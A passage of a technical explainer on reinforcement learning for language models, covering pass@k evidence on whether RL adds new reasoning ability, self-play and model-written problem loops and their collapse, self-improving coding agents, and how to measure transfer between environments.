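Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With four attempts, one of them correct, and $k=2$, there are six pairs and three of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.5. (Treating $c/n$ as the true success rate would give 0.44.) With 20 successes in 1,000 attempts and $k=256$, the estimate is 0.997. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many batches equals the true pass@k, because any $k$ attempts from the batch are as fair a sample as $k$ new ones.

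### Base models that overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics problems. On all the mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k=128$. Some trained models fell behind with enough attempts despite starting nearly 30 points ahead. The researchers found the same reversal in programming and in problems with images.

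In one of their own training runs, the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Making the trained model's choices as varied as the base model's recovered only a little of the drop in pass@256, so entropy collapse was only part of the cause.

From this, Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL does not give language models new reasoning abilities. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. For two of these competition problems, they also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. Those solutions were among the base model's most likely ones, but two problems are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general.

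The comparison with distillation is more persuasive. A small model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every $k$. The test can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and it detected no such expansion from RL.

Even if they are right, RL still has a lot of room to improve these models. In their runs, the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

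### Lucky guesses and familiar problems

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. It would score 12% on pass@128, 64% on pass@1024 and more than 99.9% on pass@8192. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model's answers vary more than a trained model's, so luck probably helps the base model more as $k$ grows.

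Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to AIME problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. On easier school problems, the figures were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the reversal, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results are better evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

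Contamination is harder to rule out. If a base model's pretraining data included the test problems or very similar ones, the model may recall a solution in a few attempts out of a hundred. Its pass@k will then be high before RL starts, and RL can do little more than make the model recall the solution more often. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that this is at least part of the reason for the pessimistic results. On problems the base model can already solve, the model has little need for a new skill. They add that an average over easy and hard problems can hide new skills on the hard ones.

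### Training for longer on more kinds of task

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) became the main counterexample. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. Training penalised the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself, so ProRL periodically updated that copy, among other measures, to keep the model exploring. ProRL reported that the trained model could solve problems its base model could not, most clearly in puzzles that the base model did badly on.

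A later test gives a less favourable picture. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a team that included some of ProRL's own researchers, compared the two models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They counted how many questions each model had solved at least once. For the second version of ProRL, the results were:

| | Trained model solved it | Trained model did not |
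|---|---|---|
| Base model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Base model did not | 48 | 793 |

Training had therefore enabled the model to solve 48 new questions but left it unable to solve 175 that it could solve before. Two identical models would also show some gains and losses by chance, but in roughly equal numbers. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. In a few families of puzzles, such as graph colouring, an earlier ProRL model still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On another set of graph-colouring puzzles, it solved 96% at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

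Some of the losses may be problems that the base model solved only by lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the base model solved 93.3% within 8,192 attempts and the earlier ProRL model solved 83.3%. That is a difference of three problems, and random guessing would solve nearly all 30 in that many attempts. But Wu and colleagues also found more losses than gains outside mathematics, and in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, though the larger models lost much less.

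They also trained one base model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, with supervised training on worked solutions and with RL. Supervised training kept or widened the range of problems the model solved on all six benchmarks, while RL narrowed it on four. On Minerva, the RL model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the supervised model. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9% and the RL model 55.2%. Since the starting model and the problems were the same, the loss of range comes at least partly from the training method.

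The number of attempts per problem during training may be one cause. If a correct step has a probability of 1%, a group of 16 attempts will usually miss it. Training may then make that step even less likely by raising the probability of the steps that earned a reward. With 512 attempts, the chance of missing the step falls to 0.6%.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training the ProRL model, which had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With 16 attempts per problem, its mathematics score rose only from 61.7 to 62.0 after another 134 hours. With 512 attempts per problem, the mathematics score reached 63.0 after 174 hours, and the programming score rose from 52.0 to 54.2. The researchers conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration rather than a limit of RL. But at roughly equal computation, the larger number of attempts added only a third of a percentage point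 to the average pass@1. A gain in pass@1 also doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### What counts as new

A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so in principle a base model with unlimited attempts would write any finite text, including every solution that RL could find. The definition of a "new" ability therefore has to include solving tasks that the base model had some small chance of solving before training.

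Wu and colleagues count a problem as within a model's reach if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt is above some small threshold $\epsilon$. The number of attempts limits how small an $\epsilon$ anyone can test. If 256 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. If 8,192 attempts all fail, that bound drops to about 0.04%. A claim that a model has gained an ability is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

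Even with a threshold, "more reliable" and "newly able" can describe the same change. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the problem with probability $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000, so its pass@256 is below 1%. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now usually solve the problem within a dozen or so attempts, when before it would almost certainly have failed in 256.

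*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile the view that training adds ability with the view that it adds only reliability. The chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning, so practice on problems a model can already solve can make longer ones solvable. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes which outputs a model produces but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. By the same reasoning, this finding doesn't settle the dispute, because a model could gain or lose the ability to solve many problems through such a change in outputs.

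Someone who wants to use the model should care about what it can do in a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, a model that goes from succeeding in 1 in 27,000 attempts to 1 in 8 has gained a new ability.

### Skills that were missing at the start

The clearest way to test whether RL can teach something new is to build a task the model cannot have seen. Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another sorts the letters, so applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "aehist". They first taught an eight-billion-parameter model what each function does. They then trained it by RL, without showing the definitions again, and tested it on functions left out of the RL stage.

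The outcome depended on the training problems. RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on combinations of two and near zero on longer ones. RL on combinations of two raised accuracy on combinations of three from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%, though the model had never trained on combinations that long.

A control model, given supervised training on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems, never got above 2.6% on combinations of three functions. In this experiment RL did better than supervised training, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found in mathematics.

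The results on combinations of five functions also go against the pessimistic pattern at large $k$. The lead of a model trained on single functions and pairs grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could often solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank as $k$ grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. The same training run can therefore appear to add ability or only reliability, depending on the problems tested.

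RL on combinations also changed the model's errors. Before it, the model ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong. The model had evidently learned to work through a combination in order. However, the tasks are artificial, and mathematics does not divide so neatly into named skills.

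In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned Manufactoria, a puzzle game from 2010, into a small programming language that could not have been in any model's training data. In one family of problems, the program has to accept a tape of coloured marks if it contains a given sequence. Before RL, a model with four billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL did not improve the model, because every attempt earned zero reward.

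They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps. Almost no program passed all its tests, but the model could now occasionally produce a complete solution by chance, so they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved essentially every test problem.

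The model went from no successes in 12,800 attempts to a success rate of nearly 100%, which is hard to describe as only a gain in reliability. Plateaus can also mislead, since anyone who had stopped the run at step 400 would have concluded that the task was beyond the model. But the method doesn't always work. On a harder family of problems from the same game, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never solved a problem.

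In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned to combine features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, and solved 60% to 70% of some combined problems. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats perfectly.

### The conditions that favour each result

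Other studies disagree about how much a model must know before RL can teach it to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025), which shares several researchers with the Manufactoria study, trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed when a problem needed two at once. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results from training on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. A set of short, one-skill exercises is therefore poorly suited to testing whether training adds new abilities.

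In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended models' skill to chains of three to five parts only if the worked examples they had learned from beforehand included some two-part problems. Without such examples, RL on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the models knew every part. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A likely explanation is that their model could already combine functions occasionally, as its 5% on combinations of three suggests, so RL had some successes to reinforce.

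A model that has only learned to keep going for longer may also seem to have learned to combine skills, because it does better on bigger problems. Park, Kaur and Arora point this out in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?*, and therefore study a number puzzle in which they can separate the size of a problem from the way its parts fit together.

The stage of training also matters. Wu and colleagues found that on two mathematics benchmarks the range of problems solved widened at first, then became narrower than it had been at the start. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that the problems in the training set are responsible. It reports that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RL, although overall pass@256 tends to fall. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256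 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower it, and the drop was larger when those rates were higher.

Much of the dispute comes from differences in the problems studied. Yue and colleagues used benchmarks where the base model could already solve many of the problems if given enough attempts. There, RL mostly improved reliability and somewhat reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The controlled studies used problems that the starting model almost never solved, and set up the training so that the model could begin to make progress. The same run can produce both gains and losses, so the average result depends on the mix of problems in the test. It is less certain how this applies to the largest models, because Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters and the two controlled studies used models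 with four and eight billion.

### Running the test on a new claim

A developer can test this in a single environment by giving the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts at each held-back task, then separately counting the tasks that only the trained model solved and those that only the base model solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the second group. It tested a training method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage came from not losing those problems. The paper used only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but the count takes little extra work once the attempts have been run.

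The test needs a second batch of attempts from the base model as a control. If the base model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts in the first batch, and a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in a second batch of the same size, without any training. Any list of problems that the base model failed the first time will include some like this, and crediting RL with solving them later would overstate what the model learned from training.

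A loss of range matters more when something can check the answers. A theorem prover can make 1,000 attempts and keep one that the proof checker accepts, so a model that solves more problems at large $k$ may be the better choice even if most of its attempts fail. A shopping agent gets one chance to buy the right product, so a rise in pass@1 is useful even if the agent has learned nothing new.

The base model's pass@256 can also help forecast how much further training will improve the model. If it is 80% and the trained model succeeds 50% of the time on a single attempt, more training could plausibly add up to 30 points without teaching the model anything new. If the trained model already succeeds 78% of the time, further gains will probably have to come from problems that the base model hardly ever solves, and ordinary practice often fails to teach a model to solve those.

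## Keep the tasks hard as the agent improves

A fixed set of problems teaches an agent less as it improves, because with GRPO the agent learns almost nothing from problems it nearly always solves. Rewards vary most between attempts when the agent succeeds about half the time. With a success rate of $p$, their variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The set is therefore most useful while many of its problems are close to the limit of the agent's ability.

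Developers can replace the easy problems by hand, but that is slow and expensive. Self-play keeps the task hard automatically, because the opponent improves along with the agent and the games stay close. Developers can get a similar effect with language models by having one model write problems for another to solve.

### Opponents that keep up

Self-play had its first famous success in backgammon. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, built at IBM in the early 1990s, started from random play and learned by adjusting its estimate of each position towards its estimate of the next one. After about 1.5 million games against itself, it played nearly as well as the best human players, and experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices. The dice probably helped by forcing the program into positions it would not have chosen.

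OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, got variety by playing about 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. It played the older versions so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it had stopped using. It beat the world champions in April 2019, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public.

The clearest case of opponents setting each other new problems is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI simulated. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The hiders earned a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. No reward mentioned the boxes and ramps lying about, but over several hundred million games the two teams went through six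 stages:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders moved boxes to block the doorways and built shelters.
3. The seekers pushed ramps against the walls and climbed over.
4. The hiders took the ramps into the shelter before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter, using a quirk of the simulated physics.
6. The hiders locked every box and ramp in place before hiding.

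This is the kind of autocurriculum that Leibo and colleagues described. The researchers reported no seventh stage, which fits the expectation of Leibo and colleagues that players will settle down in a game with few strategies. (How much the agents could use outside the game is a separate matter, which needs transfer tests.)

### What self-play leaves out

An agent that practises against itself sees only the positions its own play produces. If strong players never create a certain kind of position, the agent may become superhuman without learning to handle it.

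This happened in Go when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. Its main trick is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo misjudges the safety of groups that form a loop and reacts too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

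A score of 97% corresponds to an Elo lead of about 600 points, so the attacker would rate about 600 points above KataGo. Yet it loses to amateurs who rate thousands of points below KataGo. No single scale of strength can describe both results, and KataGo's very high rating did not indicate the weakness.

The weakness was difficult to train away. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which protected it against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained a new attacker against the corrected network, and it won 91% of the time. They also tested two other defences. New attackers won 81% of their games against a network trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a network with a different design, mostly with new versions of the ring trick. These tests date from 2024, so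 they don't show how well KataGo's present networks would hold up.

In Schaul's terms, the feedback was perfect, since the rules decide who won, but coverage failed. More self-play of the same kind does little to fix this because it mostly produces similar positions. A high rating is good evidence that an agent will do well against opponents who play normally. Anyone who needs the agent to withstand people looking for its weaknesses should train an attacker against it, and do so again after every fix.

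### Models that write their own problems

A language model learning mathematics has no opponent, so it needs another source of fresh problems. Two systems from 2025 have the model write its own. In Absolute Zero, one model is both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output. Python runs the program to get the right answer, so the system needs no human-written tasks.

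R-Zero writes ordinary mathematics questions, which have no interpreter to answer them. It uses two copies of one base model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe the loop, which repeats these steps:

1. The challenger writes a batch of questions, and the solver, which does not change during this phase, answers each one several times.
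2. A program groups matching answers. It takes the most common answer as the correct one and records the share $p$ of answers that agree with it.
3. The challenger trains on a reward that is highest when $p$ is one half, minus a penalty for questions whose wording resembles others in the batch.
4. The challenger then stops training and writes a fresh set of questions. A filter drops those the solver finds too easy or too hard, for example by keeping only values of $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8.
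5. The solver trains on the remaining questions and earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority.

Without the penalty, the challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The challenger's reward is 1 if five of the solver's ten answers agree, 0.2 if nine agree, and 0 if all ten agree. This rewards questions near the limit of the solver's ability, so the challenger has to find harder ones as the solver improves.

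But $p$ measures only agreement, and the solver's most common answer can be wrong. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and something else twice. The challenger gets the full reward because half the answers agree. The program records 12 as correct, and training makes the solver more likely to answer 12. Questions on which all the answers agree usually have more reliable labels, but they earn the challenger nothing. A question with two possible readings can also earn the full reward.

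The questions get harder, at least in R-Diverse, Li and colleagues' improved version of R-Zero. They took 200 questions from each of five iterations and had a stronger model, GPT-4o, supply the reference answers. The solver from the first iteration got 55% of the first set right but 41% of the fifth. Each new set was also close to the intended difficulty, since the solver that the challenger had trained against got between 47% and 50.5% of it right.

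### How the loop runs down

R-Zero's gains did not last. Li and colleagues ran it for five iterations on base models with four and eight billion parameters and averaged the scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Base model | R-Zero, iteration 3 | R-Zero, iteration 5 | R-Diverse, iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

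The smaller model lost nearly everything it had gained. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated questions, which R-Zero's penalty mostly fails to detect. The penalty compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the challenger can repeat old questions in later iterations. It also compares wording, so it treats a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits as different from the same puzzle about the wheels of cars. GPT-4o compared R-Zero's new questions with similar earlier ones, and the share it judged equivalent to an old question rose from 71% to 84% over the run.

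R-Diverse keeps a memory of all earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To catch repeats that are worded differently, it has a model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, then compares the programs. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training so that the solver doesn't forget them. Removing the memory system, including this replay, lowered the smaller model's final score from 52.6 to 49.6, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it to 50.5. Even with the full method, GPT-4o classified more than half of R-Diverse's questions as repeats.

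Five iterations are also a short test. The solver trains for 15 steps in each, or 75 in all, whereas the RL runs in earlier sections lasted hundreds or thousands of steps. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on the same four-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. They date the decline from round 9, though accuracy was already down to 38.3% in round 8. The model's range also shrank, with pass@8 falling from 75.4% to 55.6% and the average number of different correct solutions per problem falling from 2.6 to 1.4. The earlier RL runs that narrowed a model's range at least made it more reliable on a single attempt, but here that reliability fell too.

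Wang and colleagues followed six self-training methods for 15 rounds, and performance with each one rose, levelled off and then declined. The methods they list include Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, so the steady rise that Li and colleagues saw over five iterations apparently doesn't continue indefinitely.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a warning sign. After each round they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round, $D_{t-1}$, and measure how badly it predicts the next round's text, $D_t$. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is the small model's average prediction error per token on data $D$, the learnable information gain is

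$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

A positive $C_t$ means the new round contains patterns the previous one lacked. In the 15-round run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Common signals such as the policy's entropy and the variance of the rewards gave no clear warning. Across the six methods, $C_t$ fell below a preset threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below what the best saved version of each model would have scored.

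The measure is useful as an alarm, but its name promises too much. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, then

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(D_t\,\|\,D_{t-1}) + H(D_t) - H(D_{t-1})$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new data's distribution differs from the old one and is never negative. The other two terms give the change in entropy. A round of random text would score high, although nobody can learn anything from it, as with the cellular automaton whose output looked random. A round with new content can also score zero if its entropy falls by as much as the divergence. A score of zero is therefore a reason to look at the questions themselves, which may have stopped changing or may be changing while becoming narrower.

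In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped the loop at this point and added problems from outside. This raised the model's average mathematics score by a further 2.1 points, as one would expect if the loop was no longer producing useful training material.

Other groups have seen early gains fade at about the same stage. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which two mathematics models trained on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third iteration, the smaller model had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations brought little improvement or made the models worse.

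An agent's performance can decline even when it doesn't write its own problems. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of competitive programming tasks, with tests to check every answer. In one long run with a plain policy-gradient method, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall. GRPO did better over a series of runs, but each run still ended about 17 points below its peak. To find out whether self-written problems are causing a decline, a developer can train the same model in the same way on a fixed set of problems. If the score collapses there too, better problems will probably not fix it.

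### Filter the problems before adjusting the reward

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that developers should control which problems enter the training set before they redesign the reward, which is the usual response to a collapsing loop. In their loop, which is like Absolute Zero's, a four-billion-parameter model writes Python programs and predicts their output. Their filter runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish and print the same output.

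They varied two rewards separately. The solver earned a reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and judged failure either against the real output or against the output that the proposer itself had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a tiny language of 15 operations on whole numbers, where every valid program has exactly one output. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language. Afterwards it was:

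| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python, filtered | Python, unfiltered | Tiny language, filtered | Tiny language, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Claimed output | Real output | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |

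With the filter, every combination learned, even the one in which neither reward used the real output. Without it, every combination collapsed in Python.

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. Some Python programs print something different each time, for example because they list the members of a set, whose order Python does not fix. These programs have no single right answer, so a reward based on their real output is close to random. They gradually filled the training set, so even a solver with access to the real outputs had little to learn from.

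A solver rewarded for agreement fails differently, because it can get the full reward by giving the same answer in all 16 attempts, even if that answer is wrong. Once it does, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has no gradient to correct it. Within about 200 steps, the solver in the unfiltered Python runs was almost perfectly consistent and almost always wrong. Ambiguous programs make this failure easier, so the agreement reward ends up highest on the worst data.

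Pu and colleagues found that, when the solver's reward was agreement and there was no filter, the Python run collapsed sooner with a proposer that could check real outputs than with one that relied on its own claims. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one would expect checking real outputs to make the loop safer. They suggest that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner, more regular programs, on which the solver could more quickly settle on one habitual answer. This finding is less secure than their main result. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in speed, and in the tiny language the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

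Results from the tiny language also qualify the claim that no reward works without a filter. Solvers trained there on real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without one, because the language rules out ambiguous programs. The loop needs problems with one definite answer, which either a filter or the language itself can guarantee. Neither guarantees this for mathematics questions written in English. According to Yu and colleagues' survey, most research on self-play in language models stays in fields where a program can check the work.

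A filter that lets through even a few bad programs is more dangerous than it looks. Pu and colleagues let in a fraction of the programs that had failed the check, in a loop where neither reward used the real output. At 5%, accuracy on output prediction was 0.668 instead of 0.674, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. Even then, the average over several kinds of task was slightly above its starting level, so the average alone would not have revealed the collapse.

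Even with the filter, learning eventually stops. Late in the strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training set. In the run where both rewards used real outputs, learning was fast for about 160 steps while new problems kept arriving, slower until about step 440 while the solver reused old ones, and then stopped. Loosening the filter did not help, because there were too few problems at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time, but the system would then no longer be closed.

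### Whether a larger model lasts longer

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the most hopeful evidence that such loops can run for longer. It trains models to use software tools, such as a flight-booking function, without human-written examples. A generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call to one or more of them. The generator gets the full difficulty reward when the solver succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time, less outside that range, and nothing if the solver never succeeds, since the task may then be faulty. Other rewards depend on whether the tool exists, whether the call includes every required detail and whether those details appear in the request.

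After three iterations, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had raised its average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 24.9 to 47.8. The best version of the same model trained on an existing dataset scored 46.1. By the third iteration, the generator was writing requests that had several constraints and needed two connected calls, such as a request for a flight and a hotel with compatible dates.

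Much of the gain did not depend on the generator improving. When Acikgoz and colleagues kept the generator fixed, the solver still reached 41.7, so training the generator along with the solver added about 6 of the 23 points. Sharing one set of weights between the two roles hurt more than freezing the generator, and reduced the score to 30.4. The two roles apparently interfered with each other, although Absolute Zero and the filtered runs by Pu and colleagues worked with a single model.

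They then extended the training to five iterations. The smaller models peaked at around the third and then levelled off or declined slightly, while a three-billion-parameter model was still improving at the fifth. Larger models may be able to learn from themselves for longer, but three billion was the largest size tested. That model had also gained only 4.5 points after three iterations, compared with 23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and a model that improves more slowly takes longer to level off, whatever its final score. R-Zero declined even with a four-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not prevent this. Running the larger model for 15 rounds, as Wang and colleagues did with theirs, would be a much better test.

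### When the practised skill improves the learner

Unlike a program that gets better at Go, one that gets better at programming can use the skill to improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that tells the model how to work. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and the system tests the changed agent on programming tasks and adds the result to an archive. Later rounds start from agents in the archive, including some that are not the current best, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine improved from 14% to 38% on its 50 practice tasks, and from 14% to 31% on the full benchmark, most of which it had not practised on.

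That system cannot change the procedure that studies past results and decides what to improve next. A hyperagent can rewrite the code for this procedure too. On the same programming tasks, hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system. Over 80 rounds, their scores rose from 14% to 34% on the practice tasks and from 8% to 27% on the full benchmark.

The change matters more outside programming, where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues also had hyperagents predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Scores on held-out tasks rose from 0 to 0.71 for the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. The first rise overstates the improvement, since the starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. After people adapted the earlier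 system to these tasks by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.35, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' scores.

There is some evidence that the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents from these runs build an agent for a new task: grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents made substantial progress within 50 attempts, while the original agent made little or none. But the underlying language model never changed, the benchmarks were fixed, and people had designed the rule for choosing which agent to modify. Zhang and colleagues say the results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

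For improvement to accelerate by itself, each gain has to make the next one come faster, even though the easiest improvements go first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for AI research as a whole. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computation to train a model to a given capability. Let $C$ be the capability of the models, and let $\dot A$ be the speed at which research raises $A$. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that follows from a 1% change in $X$. With the number of researchers and the amount of computation held fixed, progress accelerates if

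$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of earlier discoveries on the search for new ones. The second is the effect that comes through the models, since better algorithms make models more capable, which speeds up research. With made-up values of 0.4 for the first term and 0.5 × 0.6 for the second, the total is 0.7. A 10% gain in efficiency then speeds up research by only about 7%, so the growth rate falls. If models became three times as useful to research, raising 0.5 to 1.5, the total would be 1.3 and growth would accelerate. The acceleration might not last, since a shortage of computation, data or human judgement could lower the elasticities again.

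Cunningham and colleagues compare this with real data by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the loop to sustain acceleration. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so on these figures the loop is not yet strong enough. They call the estimate rough and say the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out acceleration in the near future.

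*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same kind of loop and finds that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, for instance because of other sources of growth, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before progress visibly speeds up. Rapid progress by a coding agent is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a loop could be strong but narrow, with AI systems improving rapidly at the tasks involved in AI research and much more slowly at other work.

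## Measure how much skill carries over to other environments

Measuring transfer takes two tests, because earlier practice can help an agent perform in a new environment immediately or only help it learn faster there.

### The two tests

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the base model's score in every environment, with the same prompts, turn limits and number of attempts that the trained agent will get.
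2. Train a copy of the base model in one environment.
3. Test the trained copy in the other environments without further training. This is the zero-shot test.
4. Train the copy in one of those environments for a fixed number of steps, and give an untrained copy of the base model the same training as a control. This is the learning test.
5. Repeat with each environment in turn as the first one, because transfer from A to B says little about transfer from B to A.

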